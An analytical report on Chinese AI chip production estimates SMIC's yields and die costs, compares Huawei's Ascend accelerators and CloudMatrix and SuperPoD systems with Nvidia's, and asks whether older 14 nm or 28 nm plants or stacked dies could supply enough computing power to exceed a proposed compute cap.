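Even a 20% yield is less bad than it sounds. CSIS reports that only about 41.5% of Nvidia's dies were free of defects when the company moved to TSMC's 7 nm process in 2020. If that figure refers to Nvidia's A100, which has an 826 mm² die, TSMC had about 0.11 defects per square centimetre. At that density, 48% of 910C dies would be free of defects.

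Reports about SMIC's "5 nm" process are harder to use because they rarely state a die size. In spring 2025, Park Yoo-ak, an analyst at the South Korean firm Kiwoom Securities, expected yields of about 30%, compared with more than 90% at TSMC, according to a Korean news report that a user reposted on SemiWiki. The technology news site Wccftech covered a tipster's claim of 60% to 70%, which another tipster dismissed as invented.

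If Park's 30% refers to a 400 mm² die, it implies about 0.30 defects per square centimetre, and 66% of phone chips would work. In that case the forecast and the rumour roughly agree. If it refers to a phone chip, the defect density is 0.88 per square centimetre, and only 3% of 400 mm² dies would work.

The later evidence is indirect. In December 2025, Tom's Hardware quoted Rajesh Krishnamurthy of TechInsights, who expected N+3 to have "significant yield challenges" because of its tightly spaced wires. *SMIC Posts Record $9.3B in 2025 Sales* (2026), by the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce, linked poor 7 nm yields to a fall in SMIC's gross margin from 22.0% to 19.2% in one quarter, though margins can fall for other reasons. Ahmad and Wagner concluded in June 2026 that N+3 is less mature than TSMC's N6 and costs more. None of these sources gives a yield for the Ascend 950's dies, and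 the example's 35% yield could easily be wrong by a factor of two in either direction.

### The price of a working die

The evidence on prices is no better. The Financial Times's 2024 report cited three people connected to Chinese chip designers, who said SMIC charged 40% to 50% more than TSMC for 7 nm and 5 nm products. *SMIC Reported to Complete 5nm Chips by 2025* (TrendForce, 2025) relayed a claim that SMIC's 5 nm wafers could cost up to 50% more than TSMC's, with a third of the yield. Park gave nearly the same numbers. These later claims are so similar to the 2024 report that they may just repeat it.

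It is also unclear whether the premium applies to a wafer or to a working chip. Park attributes the higher price to the low yield, which suggests that it applies to a working chip. If so, adding the premium to the wafer price and then dividing by a low yield would count the same loss twice. Price can also be far from cost, since a foundry with scarce capacity can charge more than it spends and a subsidised one can charge less.

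Huawei's purchases from TSMC give a rough starting point for the wafer price. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei bought about $500 million of 7 nm wafers through a shell company in 2024. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, count more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC, while CSIS counts more than 2 million. If the spending and die counts cover the same orders, each die cost between $170 and $250. TSMC's 2020 defect density would give about 40 working dies per wafer, which implies a wafer price between $7,000 and $10,000. Adding 50% to the upper figure gives $15,000 for a wafer from SMIC.

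| Defects per cm² | Ascend 950 die: yield | Cost per working die | Ascend 910C die: yield | Cost per working die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 (TSMC's 7 nm process in 2020) | 64% | $160 | 48% | $390 |
| 0.26 (the example) | 35% | $300 | 18% | $1,060 |
| 0.50 (half of phone chips work) | 14% | $780 | 4% | $5,200 |

Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the Ascend 950DT. In the example, its two logic dies cost about $600, or 3% of that price. With bad yields they cost about $1,550, or 8%, which Huawei could still afford. The 910C's cost is much more sensitive to defects, and at the highest defect density its two dies would cost more than $10,000. These figures leave out testing, packaging, memory and any public money spent on the factories.

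### What subsidy can buy

A state that wants 100,000 H100-equivalents needs about 200,000 Ascend 950s. If it loses a quarter of its chips in packaging, the logic takes about 10,600 wafers and costs $160 million at 0.26 defects per square centimetre, or about 27,600 wafers and $410 million at 0.50. A government that considers the programme vital could easily find the extra $250 million, but would have much more trouble getting the extra 17,000 wafers.

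Poor yields slow a state that wants to build at the frontier, but they would barely hinder one that only needs to exceed a strict cap. The 1,600 H100s that could reach Scher and colleagues' training threshold in about a week correspond to 3,200 Ascend 950s. At the worst yield in the table, their logic would take about 440 wafers and cost less than $7 million.

China's 7 nm-class wafers seem to be physically scarce. TrendForce's *SMIC Reportedly Rations Output as China Faces Widening AI Chip Crunch* cites a November 2025 Wall Street Journal report that the authorities were rationing SMIC's output and directing it towards Huawei. They would have little reason to ration wafers if higher bids could quickly produce more. The shortage continued into summer 2026, when Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, called this capacity a more immediate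 constraint than chip design.

Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have enough capacity for Huawei's Ascend dies by the end of 2025, leaving memory as Huawei's bottleneck. A wafer shortage could still limit other companies, because Huawei has priority at SMIC.

SMIC is profitable enough to absorb some losses on accelerator dies. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (Luke James, 2026) reported that the company used 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and that its net profit nearly tripled to $479.2 million. *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) reported that revenue rose again in the third quarter, to a record $3.19 billion. These results don't show that accelerator dies are profitable, because they cover the whole company, and the AI-related products that SMIC's co-chief executive credited for the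 growth included power, memory and controller chips.

Subsidies could shift existing wafers from phone chips to accelerators. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2025 that SMIC devoted a relatively small share of its capacity to Ascend dies because phone chips were more profitable. In the example, a wafer that provides logic for 25 Ascend 950s could have made about 320 phone processors. A government could pay or order SMIC and Huawei to give up those phone processors, but this would raise accelerator output only until all the suitable wafers had been switched.

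Money can also pay for new production lines. Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* reports that SMIC, Hua Hong and several chipmakers linked to Huawei are expanding or preparing to start production with strong government backing. This spending won't add any wafers until the factories have their tools and can run the process.

With fewer defects, SMIC would get more accelerators from the wafers it already has. If SMIC cut its defect density from 0.26 to 0.11, each wafer would provide logic for 46 Ascend 950s, up from 25. SMIC has its best engineers working on yield, according to Patel and colleagues. But CSIS found that a shortage of inspection and measurement tools was an important reason SMIC could not improve its yield, and American export controls restrict many of those tools.

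## How much computing do the finished accelerators deliver for the power they use?

Huawei builds two accelerators from the same pair of 400 mm² logic dies. The Ascend 950PR, which uses a slower substitute for HBM, suits *prefill*, the stage in which a model reads a whole prompt at once. The 950DT has faster memory for training and *decode*, the stage in which the model writes its answer one token at a time. Each does about half as much arithmetic as an H100, so Huawei connects thousands of them to make a powerful system, which uses a lot of electricity.

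### Specifications on paper

Lockwood's *ascend 910* compiles the figures in Huawei's white paper on the 950, and ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026, in Russian) lists the company's latest plans for the 960 and 970. The table compares these chips with Nvidia's. Speeds are in petaflops (PFLOPS), or thousands of trillions of operations per second, and exclude the higher figures Nvidia advertises for calculations that skip zeros. A dash means the chip doesn't support the format or no reliable figure is public.

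| Accelerator | FP16 | FP8 | FP4 | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Power (W) | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 0.99 | 1.98 | – | 80 | 3.35 | 700 | 2022 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 288 | 8 | 1,100 | 2025 |
| Nvidia Rubin | – | 17.5 | 35 | 288 | 22 | – | Late 2026 |
| Ascend 910C | 0.78 | – | – | 128 | 3.2 | – | 2025 |
| Ascend 950PR | 0.49 | 0.92 | 1.78 | 128 | 1.6 | Up to 600 | Early 2026 |
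| Ascend 950DT | 0.55 | 1.03 | 2.01 | 144 | 4 | – | Late 2026 |
| Ascend 960DT (planned) | – | 2 | 4 | 288 | 9.6 | – | Early 2027 |
| Ascend 960PR (planned) | – | 2 | 8 | 192 | 2.4 | – | Mid-2027 |
| Ascend 970 (planned) | – | 3.6 | 14 | 288 | 14.4 | – | 2028 |

The 950's two logic dies have 36 computing cores between them, but Huawei also lists versions with 32 and 28. The 950PR in the table has 32, which is why it falls short of the one petaflop of FP8 performance that Huawei advertises. The versions with fewer cores would let Huawei sell dies that have a few faulty ones.

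The only published power figure for the 950 is for the Atlas 350, a plug-in card with the 28-core version of the 950PR. It draws up to 600 watts and performs 0.80 PFLOPS in FP8. An H100 draws 700 watts and performs 1.98 PFLOPS, so it does about 2.1 times as much arithmetic per watt.

### Why the number format matters

FP16, FP8 and FP4 are formats for numbers of 16, 8 and 4 bits. Circuits for shorter numbers need less silicon and energy, so a chip can usually do at least twice as many operations per second each time the length halves. Shorter formats are less accurate because they can represent fewer values, only 16 in the case of FP4. Developers can often run a trained model in FP4, with extra scaling factors to limit rounding errors, but training usually needs 8 or 16 bits for at least part of the calculation.

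Comparing one chip's FP4 speed with another's FP16 speed would make the first look about four times faster just because FP4 arithmetic is easier. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that the FP16 speed of Nvidia's best data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years. A popular estimate that compares FP16 on older chips with FP4 on newer ones gives nearly twice as much progress.

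Even when both chips use the same number format, the gap between them depends on the format, because designers divide the silicon differently. In FP4, the 950DT runs about twice as fast as it does in FP8, while the B300 runs three times as fast as it does in FP8. The B300 therefore leads the 950DT by a factor of 4.4 in FP8 and about 6.75 in FP4.

Whether the 950 is a step backwards for Huawei also depends on the number format. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire points out that the 950 scores lower than the 910C on total processing performance, the measure used in American export rules. He thinks Chinese foundries may be struggling to make powerful chips in quantity. The 950DT is 30% slower than the 910C in 16-bit arithmetic. But the 910C has no FP8 hardware, so it would probably run an FP8 model no faster than its 16-bit speed, and the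 950DT would run that model about a third faster than the 910C.

Specifications also overstate the performance of Huawei's chips. The 910C is specified at 79% of the H100's FP16 speed, but McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers who found that it delivers only 60% of the H100's performance.

### The gap to Nvidia, and Huawei's new roadmap

Epoch AI concludes that Huawei's chips are about four years behind Nvidia's, because the 950DT has half the FP8 speed of an Nvidia chip that began shipping in 2022. It estimates that Nvidia's B300 is currently 6.75 times as fast as Huawei's chip at FP4, and expects the gap to grow to about 17.5 times in 2027, which matches the 35 PFLOPS of Nvidia's Rubin divided by the 950's 2 PFLOPS.

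The gap in memory bandwidth is much smaller. Nvidia's B300 has twice the bandwidth of Huawei's 950DT, and Epoch AI assumes it also costs twice as much, at $40,000 versus $20,000. Both chips then provide 0.2 gigabytes per second per dollar, although the B300 still provides 3.4 times as much FP4 arithmetic per dollar. The 950DT's price is a guess, so the tie is approximate. The tie matters most for decode, where the chip spends much of its time waiting for data from memory.

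Memory bandwidth improves more slowly than arithmetic speed, which makes it easier for a follower to keep up on bandwidth. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's chips took more than three years to double. At the growth rates they found, a company four years behind would have about a seventh of the leader's arithmetic speed but more than 40% of its bandwidth.

In September 2026, after Epoch AI made its forecast, Huawei moved up the release of its next chips. In the speech *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, one of the company's chairmen, Xu (2025), had promised a single Ascend 960 for the fourth quarter of 2027, but there will now be two versions. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reports that the 960DT is due in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap,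 pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*, adds that the 960PR will have twice the FP4 speed previously expected.

If Huawei keeps these dates, Rubin would be about 8.8 times as fast as the 960DT in FP4 and 4.4 times as fast as the 960PR, well below the forecast of 17.5 times. In FP8, Rubin would be about 8.8 times as fast as either version. Similarly, Huawei has raised the 970's FP4 target from 8 to 14 PFLOPS while lowering its FP8 target from 4 to 3.6. Much of Huawei's improvement comes from FP4, the shortest number format, which helps a state more with running models than with training them.

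An earlier launch also doesn't give Huawei more wafers or memory. According to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026), Huawei admitted at the same event that it cannot meet demand.

### Making up for weak chips with more of them

Chip companies connect accelerators into groups with a fast network, and connect the groups to each other with a slower one. Huawei's groups are much larger than Nvidia's standard rack, the NVL72.

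| System | Chips | Data each chip can send (TB/s) | Full speed between all chips at once? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia NVL72 (Blackwell) | 72 | 0.9 | Yes |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 0.4 | Yes |
| Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD | 8,192 | 1.0 | No |

CloudMatrix 384 fills 16 racks, 12 with Ascend 910Cs and four with network switches. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) compares it with an NVL72 that uses Nvidia's GB200 chips, the generation before the B300. Each Ascend has about a third of a GB200's speed, but CloudMatrix has more than five times as many chips. It reaches 300 PFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic, almost double the NVL72's figure, with 3.6 times the memory and 2.1 times the bandwidth.

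By September 2026, Huawei had shipped more than 1,000 of its linked systems to over 370 customers, according to AsiaOne, though the company did not say how many chips each system contained.

The Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due at the end of 2026, connects up to 8,192 Ascend 950DTs in 160 cabinets. Xu gives its peak speed as 8,000 PFLOPS in FP8, or about 4,000 H100-equivalents. McGuire calculates that even with very generous assumptions about chip production, Huawei could build only about 600 SuperPoDs by 2027, while Nvidia makes nearly 300,000 of its racks. That is a poor commercial result, but a single SuperPoD could be enough to violate a strict compute cap. At half its peak speed, it would take about three days to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP training threshold that Scher and colleagues proposed.

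### Where a very large network slows down

A network is *non-blocking* if all its chips can send data at full speed at the same time, whichever chips they are sending to. Engineers check this by measuring bisection bandwidth, which is how much data can cross between two halves of the chips. The NVL72 and CloudMatrix are both non-blocking. CloudMatrix has slower connections, but its chips are also slower, and a 910C can send about 45% more data per operation than a GB200.

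The SuperPoD connects its chips in a hierarchy because a non-blocking network for thousands of chips would need an enormous number of switches and cables. It groups 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod of 1,024 chips, and eight pods in the full system. Chips in the same rack have short, fast connections, but data for a distant chip passes through several shared links.

Suppose each of the 64 chips in a rack can send 1 terabyte per second, but the links leaving the rack can carry only 16 terabytes per second in total. One chip sending data to another rack gets its full speed. If all 64 do so at once, each gets a quarter of a terabyte per second, and arithmetic units sit idle until the data arrives. The SuperPoD's actual ratio is unknown because Huawei advertises how much data each chip can put into the network but, as Epoch AI notes, has not published the bisection bandwidth.

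Nvidia's clusters also have a bandwidth hierarchy. A Blackwell chip can send 900 gigabytes per second within its rack but 100 gigabytes per second to other racks. Nvidia accepts this drop because its chips are powerful enough that much of the heaviest communication can stay within a group of 72. Huawei has to spread the same work over more chips, so more of the traffic must travel further.

How much speed the SuperPoD loses therefore depends on the model. It loses less with a *mixture of experts*, a model divided into many specialised parts, only a few of which process each token. Spreading the parts over more chips leaves each chip with less to store and compute. The messages between chips are tiny, so the network's capacity matters less than how quickly it sends each message. Software that keeps frequent exchanges between nearby chips also helps. But Epoch AI finds too little evidence from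 real workloads to assume that these systems make up for Huawei's weaker chips.

### The energy penalty

CloudMatrix uses 4.1 times as much power as the NVL72, according to Patel and colleagues. Because it also has more computing capacity and memory, it uses only 2.5 times as much power per unit of arithmetic, 1.9 times as much per unit of memory bandwidth, and 1.2 times as much per unit of memory capacity. The power penalty would therefore be smaller for a task limited mainly by memory than for one limited by arithmetic.

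Huawei's optical networking adds to the power use because electronics at both ends of every fibre have to convert the signals. If each of CloudMatrix's 6,912 optical transceivers draws 6 watts, together they use about 41 kilowatts, less than a tenth of the system's likely total, so most of the penalty must come from elsewhere, mainly the accelerators.

A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would need 330 CloudMatrix systems or about 540 Nvidia NVL72 racks with GB200 chips. Published power figures for one of these racks range from roughly 120 to 145 kilowatts. The calculation below uses 130 kilowatts, which puts a CloudMatrix system at about 533 kilowatts. It adds 25% for cooling and power conversion, and assumes full power all year and electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

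| For 100,000 H100-equivalents | Nvidia NVL72 | CloudMatrix 384 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 39,000 | 127,000 | 88,000 |
| Computing equipment | 70 MW | 176 MW | 106 MW |
| With cooling and power conversion | 88 MW | 220 MW | 132 MW |
| Electricity per year | 0.77 TWh | 1.93 TWh | 1.16 TWh |
| Yearly bill | $62 million | $154 million | $92 million |

The extra demand is about 120 to 150 megawatts, depending on which rack figures are used. Lockwood gives a price of $8.2 million for a CloudMatrix system, so 330 of them would cost $2.7 billion. The extra electricity would cost $92 million a year, only about 3% of that.

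The Ascend 950 may not reduce the power much. Providing 100,000 H100-equivalents would take about 246,000 Atlas 350 cards, which at 600 watts each would draw 148 megawatts before counting the servers, network and cooling. This figure is not strictly comparable with CloudMatrix's, because the Atlas 350 total is based on FP8 arithmetic and the CloudMatrix total on 16-bit arithmetic.

Nvidia claims that Rubin delivers 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of Blackwell. If this holds for ordinary workloads, Huawei's efficiency disadvantage will grow sharply in 2027. For a state trying to exceed a compute cap, though, the 220 megawatts matter more than how Huawei compares with Nvidia, and a better Nvidia chip would not increase that figure.

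### Does China's ample power supply cancel the penalty?

Patel and colleagues argue that China is short of silicon but not of power. They say that since 2011 it has added generating capacity equal to that of the entire American grid. McGuire, who is far more pessimistic about Huawei, also thinks China at least equals the United States in electricity generation.

More recent figures support them. China's National Energy Administration reported that the country used more than 10,000 TWh of electricity in 2025, about 5% more than in 2024. The example cluster's extra 1.16 TWh would be about 0.01% of that total, or 0.2% of one year's growth. China also added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025. Most of it was solar and wind, which on average produce far less than their rated power. But even at 15% of rated power, the new plants would supply an average of 60 gigawatts, and the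 whole cluster would use less than 0.4% of that.

China could power a much larger programme. Ten million H100-equivalents at CloudMatrix's efficiency would need 22 gigawatts, or about 2% of China's electricity, and China would run out of chips long before it could build that many.

In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that local governments in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were offering subsidies that cut large data centres' power bills by up to half if they used domestic chips. Halving the CloudMatrix cluster's bill would reduce it from $154 million to $77 million, only $15 million more than the Nvidia cluster's bill at full price. The subsidy would not reduce the amount of electricity the CloudMatrix cluster uses.

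In China, cheap and plentiful power offsets most of the energy penalty, but it does not ease the shortage of logic dies and memory. Huawei's approach makes that shortage worse because its cluster needs more than three times as many accelerators as Nvidia's.

Supplying power to a single site can also be difficult even when the country has enough overall. A 220-megawatt site needs its own substation and a strong grid connection, and the provinces with the cheapest power are often far from the large cities. Using an existing industrial site with a suitable connection, such as an aluminium smelter, could save time in an emergency. In a smaller country that used 100 TWh a year, a cluster like this would take about 2% of the electricity supply, which would be difficult to find quickly or without attracting notice.

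### Cooling, optics and failures

Nearly all the electricity that a cluster uses turns into heat. The CloudMatrix cluster's cooling system would have to remove 176 megawatts of heat from the computing equipment, 2.5 times as much as the Nvidia cluster's. The assumed 25% overhead covers the power for cooling, but a builder would still need more floor space and would have to install more pumps and chillers before the chips could run.

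Optical links are a weakness more specific to Huawei's design. According to Xu, copper cables can connect two cabinets at most, so larger systems need optical ones, which are less reliable. Nvidia announced an optical system for 256 H100s in 2022 but never put it into production, which Patel and colleagues attribute to its cost, power use and unreliability.

The example cluster would have about 2.3 million optical transceivers, so failures would be routine. If each transceiver failed on average once in a million hours, or 114 years, one would fail every 26 minutes. A training run can stop if the network cannot quickly route data around a failed link. Xu says Huawei has made its optical connections 100 times more reliable, and that the network can detect a fault and switch to another path within about 100 nanoseconds. Huawei is also reducing the number of parts. Lockwood reports that the Atlas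 960E, a planned system of up to 4,096 chips, replaces 48,000 conventional optical modules with 5,500 larger units placed close to the processors.

Accelerators fail as well, and Huawei's cluster has many more of them. A state would need spare chips and enough technicians to install them, and would have to test all the connections before starting a large training run. Nvidia had manufacturing problems even with its 72-chip Blackwell rack, and a full SuperPoD has more than 100 times as many chips.

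## Could 14 nm or 28 nm plants, or stacked chips, do the job?

Huawei makes up for weak accelerators by connecting more of them. A state with plentiful electricity could go further, making even weaker accelerators in older plants and using more of them. China has plenty of 28 nm capacity. In 2020 and 2021, SMIC announced plants in Beijing and Shanghai that would each process 100,000 wafers a month at 28 nm and coarser. Such plants print most layers in a single exposure, so they need less machine time per wafer and cause fewer defects. American export rules don't restrict most of the tools they use.

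The supply argument is weaker at 14 nm. The US rules of October 2022 cover tools for making logic at 16 nm or finer, and SMIC developed its 7 nm-class processes in a plant it had built for 14 nm. Making 14 nm accelerators could therefore reduce the number of wafers available for Ascend chips.

### Accelerators from older plants

Several well-known accelerators were made on 12 to 16 nm processes, including Google's TPU v3 and the first chip from Groq, an American start-up. The table gives the makers' figures for peak 16-bit speed, in trillions of operations per second (TFLOPS). The V100's 12 nm process is a refined version of TSMC's 16 nm process.

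| Accelerator | Process | Die (mm²) | TFLOPS | Power (W) | TFLOPS per watt | TFLOPS per mm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia P100 (2016) | 16 nm | 610 | 21 | 300 | 0.07 | 0.035 |
| Nvidia V100 (2017) | 12 nm | 815 | 125 | 300 | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| Google TPU v3 (2018) | 16 nm | Under 700 | 123 | 450 | 0.27 | At least 0.18 |
| Groq's first chip (2020) | 14 nm | 725 | 188 | 275 | 0.68 | 0.26 |
| Nvidia A100 (2020) | 7 nm | 826 | 312 | 400 | 0.78 | 0.38 |
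| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 4 nm | 814 | 989 | 700 | 1.41 | 1.21 |

The H100 does 3.4 times as much arithmetic per watt as the V100, and eight times as much per square millimetre. Only part of the gain per square millimetre comes from the manufacturing process. The H100 has 3.8 times as many transistors per square millimetre and a clock about 1.2 times as fast, which together explain a factor of 4.5. Better design accounts for most of the remaining factor of 1.7.

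Design can matter even more than that. The V100 does six times as much arithmetic per watt as the P100, on nearly the same process. Most of the gain comes from *tensor cores*, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. Del Sozzo and colleagues explain that each of the first tensor cores multiplied two 4×4 matrices, performing 64 multiply-and-add operations per clock cycle. A new 14 nm accelerator would have such circuits from the start, but the chips it has to match already have them.

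The number format changes the comparison again. In 8-bit arithmetic, Groq's chip performs 750 trillion operations per second, or 2.7 trillion per watt, almost the same as the H100's 2.8 trillion. The Groq chip saves power partly by having no external memory, so all its data has to fit in 230 megabytes on the die. Just storing a model with 70 billion 8-bit parameters would take more than 300 chips.

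Google's first TPU, a 28 nm chip from 2015, was a respectable accelerator. It could perform 92 trillion 8-bit operations per second on 75 watts. But it could run models but not train them, and its memory bandwidth was 34 gigabytes per second, about a hundredth of the H100's. On some of Google's language models it performed fewer than 4 trillion operations per second because it spent nearly all its time waiting for data.

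### How much speed does a newer process buy?

*Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, makes the most optimistic case for older processes. It estimates that moving an accelerator from 12 nm to 3 nm would speed up large language models by at most 2.9 times, even though the same area would hold nearly seven times as much circuitry, running more than twice as fast. Memory bandwidth does not depend on the logic process, so the part of the work that waits for memory gets no faster:

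speedup = 1 / (memory share + arithmetic share / 14.5 + latency share / 2.6)

The shares are fractions of the running time on the older chip. *Latency* covers operations too small to keep either the arithmetic units or the memory busy. With 26% of the time limited by memory, 64% by arithmetic and 10% by latency, the formula gives 2.9.

That result depends heavily on the 64%. Frontier training consists largely of huge matrix multiplications, which can keep the arithmetic units much busier. If arithmetic were the bottleneck 90% of the time and memory the other 10%, the same formula would give a speedup of 6.2.

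The article also describes a 12 nm accelerator called Galileo, which exists only in simulation. On average across standard benchmarks, it runs models 1.4 times as fast as an H100 and trains them 1.1 times as fast, mainly by moving data more efficiently. However, the H100 compared is the slower 350-watt version, and even that version beats Galileo at training BERT, the benchmark closest to today's language models. Galileo would also have to deliver 1.7 TFLOPS per watt, 2.5 times as much as Groq's chip, the best older design in the table.

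*Defying Moore* puts a typical design project at about 18 months, so a state that wanted a fast breakout would need to have the design for such a chip ready beforehand.

### The 2020 cost model

Saif Khan and Alexander Mann were much more pessimistic in *AI Chips*, a 2020 report for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They argued that older chips use so much energy that developing cutting-edge AI on them is "virtually impossible".

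Its cost model started from Nvidia's P100. According to 雷锋网's *The total cost of a TSMC 5nm chip exceeds 2,900 yuan?* (2020), the model used a hypothetical 5 nm chip of the same size, with 90.7 billion transistors, and calculated the cost of an equivalent chip on older processes. The 5 nm chip costs $426, of which $238 is for manufacturing, $108 for design and $80 for packaging and testing.

At 28 nm, the equivalent chip costs about $740 to make and uses about $2,300 of electricity a year, compared with less than $200 at 5 nm. Over three years, it costs seven to eight times as much as the 5 nm chip, mostly because of electricity. *Why AI Chips Matter* (Khan, 2020) put the general advantage of state-of-the-art chips at ten times or more, but it counted everything at 16 nm or finer as state of the art, so its argument against older chips does not cover 14 nm.

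In *Leading Edge Foundry Wafer Prices*, Jones (2020) criticised the model for applying TSMC's average margins and depreciation to every process. TSMC writes off equipment over five years, after which the cost of making a wafer falls by more than half, though foundries keep much of the saving as profit. Jones concluded that the model's wafer prices were too low at 90 nm and too high at 5 nm. But a state that owns an old plant pays the production cost rather than the foundry's price, so its wafers could be very cheap.

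Electricity is also a smaller share of the cost than it used to be. It made up more than half of the three-year cost of the model's 5 nm chip. An H100 sells for tens of thousands of dollars and, running continuously, uses about $490 of electricity a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Newer processes may also no longer make transistors cheaper. PC Gamer's *Google says per-transistor chip costs stopped getting cheaper 10 years ago* reports Google's claim, with some scepticism about the figures. Cost is therefore a weaker objection to old plants than it was in 2020, particularly for a government that doesn't need to make a profit.

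### Matching 100,000 H100s

Suppose a state wants to match the combined peak 16-bit speed of 100,000 H100s. The V100 is a reasonable model for a 14 nm accelerator because Nvidia built it in large numbers.

There is no equivalent at 28 nm, but two older Nvidia chips roughly indicate the difference. The 28 nm M40 and the 16 nm P40 were one generation apart and both drew 250 watts. The M40 performed 7 trillion 32-bit operations per second with a 601 mm² die, and the P40 performed 12 trillion with 471 mm². The P40 was therefore 1.7 times as fast per watt and 2.2 times as fast per square millimetre. The CSET model implies a larger difference in power efficiency, a factor of about 3.7, so the 28 nm estimate below is a range.

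The wafer figures assume 0.10 defects per square centimetre, because older processes should have fewer defects than SMIC's 7 nm-class ones. They also assume that a quarter of the chips are lost in packaging.

| | H100 | V100-type, 14 nm | V100-type, 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 100,000 | 791,000 | 1.74 million |
| Power for accelerators alone | 70 MW | 237 MW | 400–890 MW |
| Wafers | 4,800 | 38,000 | 83,000 |

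The same computing power in Ascend 950s would take about 10,600 wafers at the yield in the earlier example. Using 14 nm would therefore take 3.6 times as many wafers, and 14 nm production lines are also scarce. A chip like Groq's would reduce the 14 nm figures to about 20,000 wafers and 145 megawatts, if the state could accept its tiny memory.

At 28 nm, China could make enough wafers. One of SMIC's two large plants, at its planned capacity, could process 83,000 wafers in less than a month. Supplying power would be harder. Nvidia's eight-chip V100 server drew about 3.5 kilowatts, nearly 50% more than its accelerators alone. With the same overhead, plus 25% for cooling and power conversion, the 28 nm cluster would need 0.7 to 1.6 gigawatts. China could supply that, though it would be hard to hide.

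Memory and packaging are worse obstacles. Each V100 has four stacks of HBM, so the 14 nm cluster would need about 3.2 million stacks, compared with 500,000 for the H100s. Designers could place several older dies around one set of memory, but a package as fast as an H100 would need about eight V100-sized dies and draw around two kilowatts. Without such packages, the state would have to package and connect 8 to 17 times as many accelerators. Using old logic plants therefore eases the shortage of 7 nm-class wafers but worsens the other shortages.

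If the compute cap is strict, however, older plants could make enough chips to break it, provided the state has a finished design and enough memory. Scher and colleagues propose a limit that 1,600 H100s would be enough to break. Matching those H100s would take 12,700 V100-type chips, which would require about 600 wafers and 4 megawatts. At 28 nm, the state would need about 28,000 chips, 1,300 wafers and 6 to 14 megawatts.

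### Stacking dies

Stacking lets a package hold more silicon without becoming wider. HBM makers usually connect their memory dies with microbumps, tiny balls of solder. In *hybrid bonding*, a plant instead polishes two surfaces almost perfectly flat, presses them together and heats them so that the copper pads on each side fuse directly. Tom's Hardware's *China's hybrid-bonded AI accelerators could rival Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs* reports that this gives tens to hundreds of thousands of connections per square millimetre.

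These connections are dense enough that designers can split a block of logic between two layers. A signal that would have crossed the die on a long wire can instead travel through a short vertical connection. Long wires need *buffers*, circuits that boost the signal, so shortening them saves area and power.

Putting memory on top of logic also lets bandwidth grow as fast as arithmetic capacity when dies get larger. Ordinary accelerators exchange data with their memory through the edges of the die, and doubling a die's width and height gives it four times the area for arithmetic but only twice the edge length. Memory bonded to the face of the die can use the whole area for connections.

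But stacking does not increase a plant's transistors per wafer, so a state short of 7 nm-class wafers gains only the savings from shorter connections.

### What Huawei has folded so far

*LogicFolding* is Huawei's name for dividing logic between bonded layers. The first product to use it is the Kirin 9050 Pro phone chip, as Deng (2026) reported before the launch in *Huawei's new Kirin processor first to use LogicFolding tech, firm says*. Huawei claims a 13% higher peak clock speed. According to IT之家, it also claims power savings at equal performance of 41% for the fast processor cores, 58% for graphics and 66% for the AI unit.

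Some of these savings may come from extra silicon rather than folding. The chip's two dies measure about 121 mm² each, so it has roughly twice as much silicon as the 122 mm² Kirin 9030S. More silicon lets a designer run more circuits at lower speed and voltage, which saves power even without stacking.

It is also unclear how much logic Huawei folded. Downing (2026), in *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*, describes the lower die as mostly cache and input-output circuits. Bùi compares the arrangement to AMD's 3D V-Cache, which adds a layer of memory to a processor. Cache produces much less heat than busy logic, and designers can include spare rows to replace faulty ones. The phone chip is good evidence that Huawei's suppliers can bond dies in a commercial product, but weaker evidence that they could stack two layers of an accelerator.

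Huawei plans its first folded Ascend, the 990, for 2030, after refining the technique on three more generations of phone chips, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia's Feynman generation, expected in 2028, will reportedly stack dies made on a much denser process.

### Why accelerators are harder to stack

A phone chip draws perhaps 10 watts over 121 mm², or about 8 watts per square centimetre. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and even if a fifth of that goes to memory, its die produces nearly 70 watts per square centimetre. A second layer of logic drawing the same power would double this, and the heat from one layer would have to pass through the other. Running both layers more slowly would reduce the heat but give up some of the speed gained by stacking.

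Defects are the other problem. Bonding two whole wafers pairs their dies before the defective ones can be discarded, and a stack works only if both its dies do. At the defect density in the earlier yield example, about half of two-layer stacks of phone dies would work, compared with 12% for the Ascend 950's dies and, by Epoch AI's calculation, about 1% for 800 mm² dies.

As with dies placed side by side, a plant can avoid much of this loss by testing the dies first and bonding only the good ones. But it then has to align each die separately to within about a micron, and a failed bond destroys two working dies. Large dies also warp more, which makes them harder to bond well.

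### The claim that 14 nm can rival 4 nm

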